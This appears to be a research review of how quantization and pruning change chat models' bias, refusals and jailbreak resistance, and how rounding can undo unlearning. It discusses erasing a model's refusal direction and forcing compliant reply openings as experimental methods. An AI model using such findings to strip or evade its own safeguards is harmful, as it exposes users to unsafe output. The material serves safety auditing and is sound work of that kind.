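Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, put 12,148 such questions to three chat models before and after pruning. These are the results for Wanda:

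| Model | Perplexity increase, 50% pruned | Stereotyped answers, original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

At 50% pruning, Wanda kept Mistral fluent but made it more biased, a change that perplexity would miss. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda is especially dangerous because it has this effect, but at this pruning level only Mistral showed it. Gemma and Phi gave about as many stereotyped answers as before, although their perplexity rose much more than Mistral's. Pruning Phi's smallest weights instead raised its share of stereotyped answers to about a third, so Wanda was the safer method for that model.

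At 70% pruning, the models may have been close to guessing among the three options, which would produce a stereotyped answer one time in three. Before pruning, Gemma chose "unknown" 93% of the time, and about nine in ten of its other answers were stereotyped. After pruning, it chose the three options almost equally often, and only half of the answers that named a person were stereotyped. It gave many more stereotyped answers than before, but it no longer chose the stereotyped person more often than the other person.

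Rath and Maliakkal also report that 48–59% of questions that had never received a stereotyped answer received at least one at this pruning level. They asked each question five times. If a model chose answers at random, with a one-in-three chance of a stereotyped answer each time, it would give at least one to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of the questions. If it chose once at random and repeated that answer, the figure would be 33%. The reported range lies between these figures, so it isn't evidence of new stereotypes. Repeating the questions also doesn't replace repeated training, because it samples answers from only one pruned copy and doesn't show how a copy pruned with different calibration data would behave.

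A loss of caution might explain why 51.9% of Mistral's answers were stereotyped at 50% pruning, which guessing can't explain. When the original model named a person, its answer was stereotyped about 71% of the time. If the pruned model kept that preference but chose "unknown" 27% of the time instead of 60%, its share of stereotyped answers would rise to about 52%.

Milder quantization seems to have a similar effect. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) quantized three models to as few as 3 bits. On average, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which named the other person, must have roughly doubled from 6.1% to 12.7%. This supports Rath and Maliakkal's interpretation that the models mainly lost the ability to withhold judgment, though users would still see more stereotyped answers.

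The average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Shift is the net change in a rate, and churn is the share of items that change in either direction. Rath and Maliakkal's pruning paper describes a study of 50 quantized models by Hua, Lotfi and Chen. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores changed by less than 2%. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones, which is consistent with the margin account.

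Multiple-choice tests may miss some changes. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found quantized models that still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option, but showed more bias in open-ended answers. Whether that bias kept growing with stronger compression depended on which judge scored the answers.

### Components behind the unequal losses

Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda discards a small set of weights that help a model recognize when it lacks information. Such weights might score low on ordinary calibration text. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) tries to address a similar problem by adding paired sentences about different groups to the pruning objective. But Rath and Maliakkal didn't locate any such weights, and neither did the image studies, which compared whole networks before and after compression.

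The unequal losses could also come from thin margins, meaning that the model was already close to changing its answer on the affected examples. The uncertain images in Iofinova and colleagues' study and the uncertain answers in Hua and colleagues' suggest this. Restoring the removed weights in small groups could distinguish the explanations. If a rare disease depends on a few particular weights, restoring that group should recover most of its accuracy, while restoring random groups of the same size should do little. If the loss comes from many small disturbances, accuracy should return gradually regardless of which weights are restored first.

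## Audits of quantized and pruned chat models

An audit of a compressed chat model measures what users of a particular build would experience. Researchers give the original and the compressed build the same prompts and compare their refusals and their performance on ordinary tasks. Most audits test only one build per setting, so part of any difference may come from the calibration sample used for that build.

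Audits of quantized chat models have found both weaker and stronger safety, depending on the model and the method, according to the literature review in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* *Q-resafe* (2025), however, reports weaker safety with every quantization technique it compares. Some of the disagreement is probably because audits differ in how they identify refusals and in which ordinary ability they compare with refusal.

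### Refusal and answer quality in 51 builds

The 4-bit Llama copy described at the start comes from Kadadekar's audit of six small open models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and storage format. Six are reference copies, mostly with 16-bit weights, and the other 45 are compressed builds.

Of these, 34 use GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, K is the rounding scheme, and M ("medium") means that some weights keep more than 4 bits. The scheme doesn't require calibration text, unlike AWQ and GPTQ, which produced the other 11 builds at 4 bits.

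Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine builds fit this description:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
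|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine models. Seven of them are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds that Kadadekar tested. Two more of the 11, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and refusals. Only Qwen2.5-7B seems to have avoided serious damage under both methods.

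The GGUF builds did much better than the AWQ and GPTQ builds. None of the 22 GGUF builds at Q4_K_M or higher precision was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, changed by less than 3 points. Kadadekar still rejected one Q4_K_M build after further checks. Part of the advantage may come from higher precision, because Q4_K_M uses nearly 5 bits per weight on average.

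All the refusal changes in the table are whole multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 replies. If the true rate is near 50%, two independent samples of that size can easily differ by 9 points by chance. The losses of 55 points or more are far too large to be due to chance. The losses of about 12 points are less certain, although using the same prompts for both copies reduces the noise.

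Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between quality and safety across each model's builds. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If the two measures were unrelated, each model would be equally likely to show either sign, and all six would agree in only one pair in 32 on average. The mixed signs are therefore consistent with no relationship, which is still reason enough not to use quality as a substitute for a refusal test.

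### Scoring and software

The refusal changes in the table are based on a measure that Kadadekar calls direct refusal, which sometimes differs from the labels given by the judge model, gemma3:12b. By the judge's labels, the largest change in refusal rate was 51 points for GPTQ builds, compared with 68 in the table. For Q3_K_S builds it was 8 points, so the Q3_K_S change in the table would fall short of the 10-point threshold by that measure. The largest disagreement was for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, where a pattern-matching detector and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart, a gap larger than all but one of the losses in the table.

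Changes in wording may explain some of this. Builds that lost refusals also tended to make their remaining refusals longer and to open them in more varied ways, which a keyword detector can miss. Kadadekar turned this drift into a screening index. But wording can't explain all of it, because the judge also found losses of up to 57 points among the AWQ builds. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all nine hidden dangers remained under its labels. No humans checked the labels, and both models could mislabel the same kinds of replies, such as those that add a warning and then help anyway.

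The rises in quality are odd, because rounding a model's weights shouldn't make its answers 8 points better. BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so a build that switched to a plainer style might score higher without being more capable.

Differences in software are another possible cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. Programs can wrap a user's message in different formatting before passing it to the model, which can change the style of the answers and how often the model refuses, even with identical weights. Such a difference could explain why Llama-3.2-1B gained quality and lost refusals by similar amounts under two quite different rounding methods. Running the uncompressed model in all three programs would show how much of the change comes from the weights.

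### Four internal probes

Kadadekar then searched the six original models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds for an internal signal that would distinguish the dangerous builds. One probe measured each model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, and another measured changes in its confidence more generally. Neither measurement differed noticeably between the dangerous builds and the others.

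A third probe compared each build's refusal direction with the original's. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Chhabra and Khalili had also found in 2025 that the direction survives 8-bit and AWQ quantization. But a build can keep the direction while its activations shift less far along it. If the original model refused by a narrow margin, a slightly smaller shift would be enough to change the answer. Kadadekar didn't measure the size of the shift and lists it as future work.

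The fourth probe bears most directly on the idea that compression harms safety components more than others. In each layer examined, Kadadekar picked the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons took 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest (p < 0.000001).

However, the ratio was about the same in the dangerous builds as in the others, so it didn't predict which ones would stop refusing. It may also have little to do with safety. Selecting neurons by the raw difference in activation favors those with large activations in general, and these could have more rounding error whatever they respond to. A useful control would be to select neurons by the difference in their activation between two harmless kinds of text, such as recipes and legal documents, and see whether they also have 1.39 times the error.

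The sample had only 11 compressed builds, seven of them hidden dangers, so only a probe strongly related to danger would have stood out. The results rule out an easy internal test for these builds, but probes could still be more weakly related to danger.

### The safest method depends on the model

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote no new prompts but filtered an existing collection, keeping 1,067 English questions that a model would probably decline on ethical grounds. A judge model then labeled the replies. These are the shares it labeled safe:

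| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. QUIK leaves a small set of especially important values unrounded, and Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety may depend on some of them. This would fit the idea that refusal relies on a few components, but they didn't test it by rounding those values too. QUIK also reduced Mistral's accuracy on factual questions from 72% to 52%, so Mistral became much less capable overall as well as less safe.

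Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 4 points with AWQ here, compared with 62 points for Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's audit. The two audits differ in model size, but also in their prompts, software and definition of a safe reply.

Five linguists also rated replies from four versions of Llama, counting unsafe replies separately from errors such as gibberish or endless repetition. In the 2-bit QUIP# build, safe replies fell by 11.8 percentage points, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and errors by 5.6. Errors made up about half of the drop, so a test that reported only the share of safe replies would make the increase in unsafe replies look about twice as large as it was.

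Kharinaev and colleagues included a Llama model with its refusal direction erased. Linguists rated 37% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7% for the original. Yet both versions scored exactly 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so refusing a dangerous request and picking the safe option from a list are evidently different skills. Compression also affects them differently, as the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama lost 14 points on SafetyBench but only 4 on the open-ended questions.

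### Multiple-choice tests and written replies in Qwen3-4B

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3-4B, in both ways. It compared the 16-bit original with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and the other with a simpler rounding method, which the paper labels INT4.

The multiple-choice results gave no sign that safety is special. INT4 did the most damage, lowering three tests of knowledge and reasoning by 3.7 points on average and three tests of bias, truthfulness and ethics by 2.7. The written replies, which a judge model labeled, were less even:

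| Share of 300 prompts | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows detailed instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Succeeds on ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safeguards and other abilities degrade unevenly. The clearest evidence is the 11-point rise in compliance with requests to deceive, which has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points if we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples. Compliance with unsafe requests rose 4.3 points with a margin of 6, which could be chance, and AWQ lowered that rate.

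Whether INT4 harmed safety disproportionately depends on which other ability it is compared with. Instruction following barely changed, but success on ordinary user requests fell by 8 points, almost as much as compliance with requests to deceive rose. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the ordinary requests are often vague, while the instruction test is explicit, and that the deception test is subtler than the test of unsafe requests. Perhaps compression mainly hurts judgments about unclear cases, whether or not they concern safety. The original model complied with 43% of the requests to deceive, so many of them were presumably close decisions, which should change first according to the margin account.

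The two halves of the audit also differ in what they measure, as well as in their answer format. None of the multiple-choice tests measures refusal, so their scores might not have shown a loss of it even if quantization had damaged safety and knowledge in the same way.

### Lost refusals and lost coherence

Agnihotri and colleagues ran a similar set of tests on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. At INT4, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. This rise may partly reflect general damage to the model rather than a specific loss of refusal, since its score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. One of its replies to a request for an insult was a loop about not "insinuating" anyone, which neither refused the request nor fulfilled it.

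The researchers flagged a reply as looping if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. They flagged 3% of the original model's replies and 42% of the INT4 build's.

These figures put limits on how much refusal the model lost. If the judge counted every flagged reply as compliance, then 35.6% of all replies were both coherent and compliant, or about 61% of the coherent ones. If it counted fewer, the rate among coherent replies was higher. The same calculation gives 55–58% for the original model. The loss of refusal among coherent replies could therefore be as small as 3 points, with garbled text making up most of the 21-point rise, or it could be much larger. Publishing the judge's labels separately for flagged and unflagged replies would show how large it was.

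The 4B model still followed detailed instructions, so it seems to have stayed coherent, and this problem probably doesn't explain its results. The two models show why an audit should report harmful compliance separately from non-refusal, as Abbas and colleagues do.

### Heavy pruning

Pruning half of a model's weights usually does more general damage than rounding them to 4 bits. In their comparison of compression techniques, von Rad and colleagues pruned two models with Wanda and with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. They used both free pruning and the stricter pattern that keeps two weights in every four. The table sets refusals of malicious requests beside accuracy on grade-school math problems:

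| Build | Llama-3.1-8B refusals | Llama-3.1-8B math | Qwen2.5-7B refusals | Qwen2.5-7B math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 76.8% | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| Wanda, free | 77.9% | 19.5% | 85.9% | 75.8% |
| SparseGPT, free | 80.1% | 36.9% | 81.9% | 74.9% |
| Wanda, two in four | 59.5% | 4.4% | 83.8% | 39.4% |
| SparseGPT, two in four | 68.3% | 9.3% | 79.4% | 41.9% |

Pruning hurt math more than refusal in all eight builds. However, in the freely pruned SparseGPT build of Qwen, the refusal rate fell 9 points, while the score on the MMLU exam, another measure of ability, fell only 5.

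Von Rad and colleagues combine three safety results into one score: refusal of malicious requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and correct handling of harmless requests that look harmful. The score is the average of the three results, each expressed as a percentage of the original model's. For the Llama build pruned with Wanda's two-in-four pattern, the percentages are 68, 105 and 114, which average 96. This build's refusal rate for malicious requests is 27 percentage points lower than the original's, but the score makes it appear almost as safe, partly because it also declines fewer harmless requests.

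Across all 17 of their compressed models, this combined score had almost no correlation with retained performance (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). They conclude that developers can't infer safety from accuracy. That advice is sound, but the jailbreak results used to calculate the correlation look unreliable. Their judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies. Several jailbreak percentages also exactly match results from the malicious-request test, which used a different number of prompts. For example, 77.85% appears as the jailbreak result for the AWQ builds of both models and as the refusal rate of a pruned Llama. These matches are very unlikely to be chance and may be a copying error.

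The most dramatic jailbreak result needs confirmation. According to von Rad and colleagues, GPTQ cut Llama's jailbreak resistance from 87% to 37% while preserving nearly all its knowledge. But when malicious requests came without a jailbreak, the quantized model refused slightly more of them than the original.

### Mild pruning and jailbreaks

Mild compression can make models harder to jailbreak. In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), removing 10–30% of the weights with Wanda increased resistance to jailbreaks. The test combined 225 malicious tasks with ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna improved with up to 20% of their attention weights pruned, while Mistral hardly changed.

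*Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes the same pattern for pruning and extends it to quantization. Resistance rose with 10–30% pruning and with quantization down to 4 bits, then fell under heavier compression.

These results don't necessarily conflict with audits that found fewer refusals. A jailbreak often asks the model to follow a complicated setup, such as playing a character who has no rules. A slightly weakened model might lose track of the setup before it stops recognizing the harmful request inside it. It would then resist more jailbreaks even though its safeguards were no stronger. Testing the same builds on plain harmful requests, and on harmless tasks with equally complicated instructions, would help distinguish a loss of instruction-following ability from a change in safeguards.

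### Removing whole layers

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed entire layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing the layers that least changed the direction of the activations passing through them. They removed two of 16 layers from each of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

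The calibration data consisted of 126 examples in six equal groups, one of them drawn from a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, so harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary web text. Pruning still reduced the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. Better calibration data may not help much if the score, like this one, contains no term for the model's errors.

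Other abilities dropped even further. Function calling (writing a correctly formed command for an outside program) fell to 0–5% of its original score, and math fell to 0–7%.

The safety score that Dhoka and colleagues use alongside these figures overstates how well refusal survived pruning. It averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that never refuses anything gets 50%. The pruned models kept 75–85% of their original scores, but only 29–64% after subtracting that 50% baseline from the scores before and after pruning. Even then, safety held up better than function calling and math in every model.

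The results of removing only one layer support the same order, but less clearly. Llama kept at least 75% of every score except math, which fell to 35%. Because the safety score has a 50% floor, a score at that level could still reflect a considerable loss of refusals.

The drop in refusals may also be partly due to lost coherence. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. It agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 replies, but nobody checked whether the replies that didn't refuse were harmful. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's function calls were readable as commands, so some of its answers to unsafe prompts may have been incoherent too.

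### Does refusal fail before ability?

Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds are the strongest example of refusal failing before ability, if their quality scores reflect real ability. A milder example is the 4-bit QUIP# build of Llama in Kharinaev and colleagues' audit, whose safe replies fell by 8.6 points while its accuracy on factual questions fell by only 1.8. Ability failed before refusal in Dhoka and colleagues' four models, in most of von Rad and colleagues' pruned builds, and in Mistral with QUIK. The results for Qwen3-4B could support either order.

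Most cases in which refusal failed first involve 4-bit quantization, and most of the opposite cases involve heavy pruning. The severity of the damage could explain this even if both methods target the same parts of the model. Mild damage may change only close decisions, including some refusals. Severe damage also ruins long answers, so refusal no longer stands out.

The choice of ordinary task matters just as much. A math solution or a function call can fail at any of many steps, whereas a refusal may depend mostly on its first few words. If compression makes every step 95% reliable, a 30-step task succeeds about 21% of the time, while a one-step decision succeeds 95% of the time. Math would appear to fail first even though every step degraded equally. BERTScore has the opposite bias, since an answer with a serious mistake can still resemble the reference. A fairer comparison would set refusal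 beside another short decision that the original model makes with similar confidence, such as whether a message is a complaint.

The audits also use different safety prompts. Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and morally gray requests to deceive gave different results, sometimes for the same build. Scoring also affects the results, and in Kadadekar's most extreme case its effect was larger than most of the compression effects.

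Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, may also explain why audits conflict. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose quantization lowers the probability that a model begins with a refusal from 90% to 75%, and the only alternative is a helpful answer. At temperature zero, both versions would refuse every time, so an audit would find no effect. At temperature 1, compliance would rise from 10% to 25%. High temperatures can weaken refusal even without compression. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), two internal features linked to refusal were active less often at the start of a reply at temperature 2 than at temperature 1.

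Most of the models in these audits have 8 billion weights or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies focused on general chat models, so there is little evidence on models that reason at length before answering. Longer outputs give small errors more room to accumulate, but they also give the model more chances to detect a harmful request.

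Even the clearest losses of refusal could reflect general fragility to disturbance rather than an effect specific to rounding. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* points out that earlier audits of quantized models, including those by Kadadekar and by Kharinaev and colleagues, didn't compare rounding with a different disturbance of the same size.

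## Controlled comparisons: rounding error against other changes of the same size

Researchers can test whether rounding in particular changes refusals by adding a different error of equal size to the original weights and checking whether refusals change in the same way. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) used artificial errors like this to study general performance. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) applied the idea to refusal.

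### Two models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, each compressed by plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights. Kaya planned the main tests before obtaining their data, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry. The original and compressed builds of each model always answered the same prompts at temperature zero.

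An 8-bit build of each model showed how much the results vary when compression does almost no damage. On harmful requests, the judge model's label changed for 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A changed label on one prompt is therefore not evidence that quantization damaged the model, so Kaya looked at net changes in the rate.

There were two main tests. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request plus the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued from there. Those tokens came from a copy of the model with its refusal direction erased. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt and began its own reply. The table gives the change in compliance from the original to the 4-bit build, in percentage points:

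| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start, 562 requests | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, 400 jailbreaks | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks before quantization and 34.8% after. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The drop disappeared when Kaya made every reply begin with "Sure, here is", so it seems to depend on how Llama opens its reply.

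Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced which reply. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points under these labels, three times the judge's figure, probably because Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens. Many replies opened like a refusal and had only begun to comply when they reached the cap, and the judge often counted these as harmless.

The human labels are good evidence of the direction of the shift, but not of its size. The higher figure, 19.4 points, has a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labeled every pair where the judge gave the two builds different verdicts, but those pairs account for only about 4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs that represent 461 prompts.

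### More refusals of harmless requests

Llama's 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%. The odds of refusal rose by similar factors, about 1.5 for the harmful prompts and 1.7 for the harmless ones. We'd expect this if the build had become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style prompts in general, without getting better at distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones. Its refusal rate hardly changed on plain harmless requests from XSTest.

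The result for harmless requests is tentative, because only 22 answers changed and Kaya hadn't planned the comparison. Quantization also doesn't make every model refuse more often. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same harmless prompts fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

### Shuffled, random, reversed and scaled errors

A weight's rounding error is its rounded value minus its original value. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.23 became 0.20 and a weight of 0.04 became 0, so the errors were −0.03 and −0.04. Kaya altered the errors in several ways and added them back to the original weights:

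| Build | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Real error | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Reversed error | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled error | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Half the error | 0.215 | 0.02 |
| Twice the error | 0.17 | −0.04 |

Kaya shuffled the rounding errors within each group of 64 weights. In another set of builds, Kaya replaced the errors with random noise, scaled to change each matrix row by the same total amount as rounding did. As a check, Kaya added the real errors unaltered, which closely reproduced both shifts.

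These are the changes in compliance for the two models that had shifted, each in the test where it had done so:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Three shuffled builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three noise builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of these six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
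| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random builds' average shift toward compliance was close to zero, so refusal does not weaken under just any disturbance of this size. The effect grew almost in proportion to the real error, and the reversed error moved each model the other way, although neither reversed result is significant alone. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

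That conclusion does not imply that rounding errors are especially bad for refusal. If a model responds in proportion to an error, reversing any error will reverse its effect, even if the error is pure noise. Random errors will also average out to zero, because each is as likely as its reverse. One noise build made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and the reverse of that noise would presumably have made it less compliant.

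The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that these models lose refusals whenever something disturbs their weights. It leaves open whether a real rounding error behaves like one unusually influential draw of random noise. Llama's six random builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts its real shift less than two standard deviations from their average. Qwen2.5-3B's real shift is nearly three standard deviations from the average of its random builds. Some of the spread among builds is measurement error, and six builds give only a rough estimate of that spread.

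In Llama, all three shuffled builds reduced compliance, while all three noise builds raised it. Shuffling keeps the largest errors in the groups where rounding put them, whereas the noise spreads error evenly along each row. The effect on compliance may depend on which groups receive the most error, but three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

### Why likelihood can miss the change

With half the real rounding error, Llama's loss on the original model's harmless replies rose by only 0.005 nats per token (about a 0.5% increase in perplexity), but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

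Halving the error reduced the loss in likelihood to about an eighth of its full value, but the change in compliance only to a little over half. One reason may be that the original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies. Near that optimum, small changes to the weights reduce likelihood very little, and the reduction grows at least with the square of the change. Compliance with jailbreaks need not be at a minimum or maximum, so it can change in direct proportion to the error.

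The number of bits didn't predict the shifts either. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although another format with the same 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more compliant. MXFP4, a 4-bit format, reduced likelihood more than the other working formats did. It barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate but reduced Llama's free-start compliance by 16.0 points.

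Audits of the same model can therefore produce different results. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant change on jailbreaks. The two audits also used different prompts and software.

### Same-size errors and other behaviors

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) ran similar controls on a harmless behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained copies named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for copies trained on neutral sequences.

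Two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, had errors of nearly equal size but opposite effects. HQQ raised the probability to about 64%, and NF4 lowered it to about 29%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups left the preference from 0.2 to 1.6 times as strong as in the 16-bit model. Refusal is evidently not the only behavior that depends on how the errors are arranged.

How the model learned the behavior may matter too. When Masud and Shefa trained copies on text that openly praised pandas, the preference was about five times less sensitive to the choice of method. They also trained these copies for much less time, and the weights changed by a different amount, so the kind of text may not be the cause.

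*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that rounding can reduce ordinary accuracy less than noise of the same size. A model with 1.7 billion weights answered 61.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly after 4-bit rounding and 50.0% with noise. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, rounding scored 35.1%, while two noise builds scored 38.6% and 33.4%, so a single noise build is a poor baseline.

### The refusal direction after compression

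Compression might change refusals by altering the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for this direction again in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found one in every copy. In the copies they tested, erasing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

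In the quantized copies, the new direction was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In copies with half their weights pruned, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why earlier studies found quantized models safer than pruned ones.

Their own results only weakly support that. In two pruned copies of Llama-2-7B, the direction was nearly equally similar to the original (0.35 and 0.34), but one copy complied with 17% of harmful requests and the other with 60%. The original model complied with 16%, so the first copy refused almost as often even though its direction had changed greatly.

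The low similarities may also come partly from the search method, which picks the most effective direction from any layer and token position. In four of the five pruned copies, it picked a different layer or position than in the original model. In the fifth, it picked the same layer and position, and the similarity was 0.90. Comparing directions at a fixed layer and position would show how much pruning itself changed them.

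Kaya instead measured how far each build's activations moved along the original refusal direction at the start of a reply. In Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, the real rounding error moved the activations away from refusal by 0.80 units, and the reversed error moved them slightly toward refusal. In Llama's free start, the real error moved them slightly toward refusal. Both results match the changes in behavior.

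However, similar movements occurred without any change in behavior. One noise build moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations 0.66 units away from refusal without a significant rise in compliance. In the free start, the real 4-bit build moved them further, by 1.42 units, and compliance didn't rise either. Llama's doubled error caused the largest rise in refusals but moved its activations away from refusal. A developer therefore can't use this measurement instead of testing written replies.

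### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as private data or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before this rounding and 83% after. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

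Such methods use very small training steps, so they barely change each weight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24. If 4-bit rounding allows only multiples of 0.10, both values round to 0.20, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the allowed values are only about 0.0055 apart, so the two values stay different.

The detailed scores support this account. Four unlearned models scored between 27 and 46 on questions about news articles they were supposed to forget. After rounding, they scored between 50 and 54, close to the 54 of the original model's 4-bit copy. Their scores on articles they were supposed to remember also recovered, from 23–39 to 46–49. Rounding seems to have undone the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting, as it would if it returned the models close to the original.

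A small change can still matter if a weight is already close to a rounding boundary. If unlearning moves every weight by a tenth of a step, about one in ten will cross a boundary and move by a full step. The rest return to their old rounded values, but the average change survives. In their panda models, Masud and Shefa found that over 99% of the training change survived 4-bit rounding by a similar measure. Forgetting might therefore fail because rounding concentrates a small change to every weight into larger changes to a few, not because it erases the change completely.

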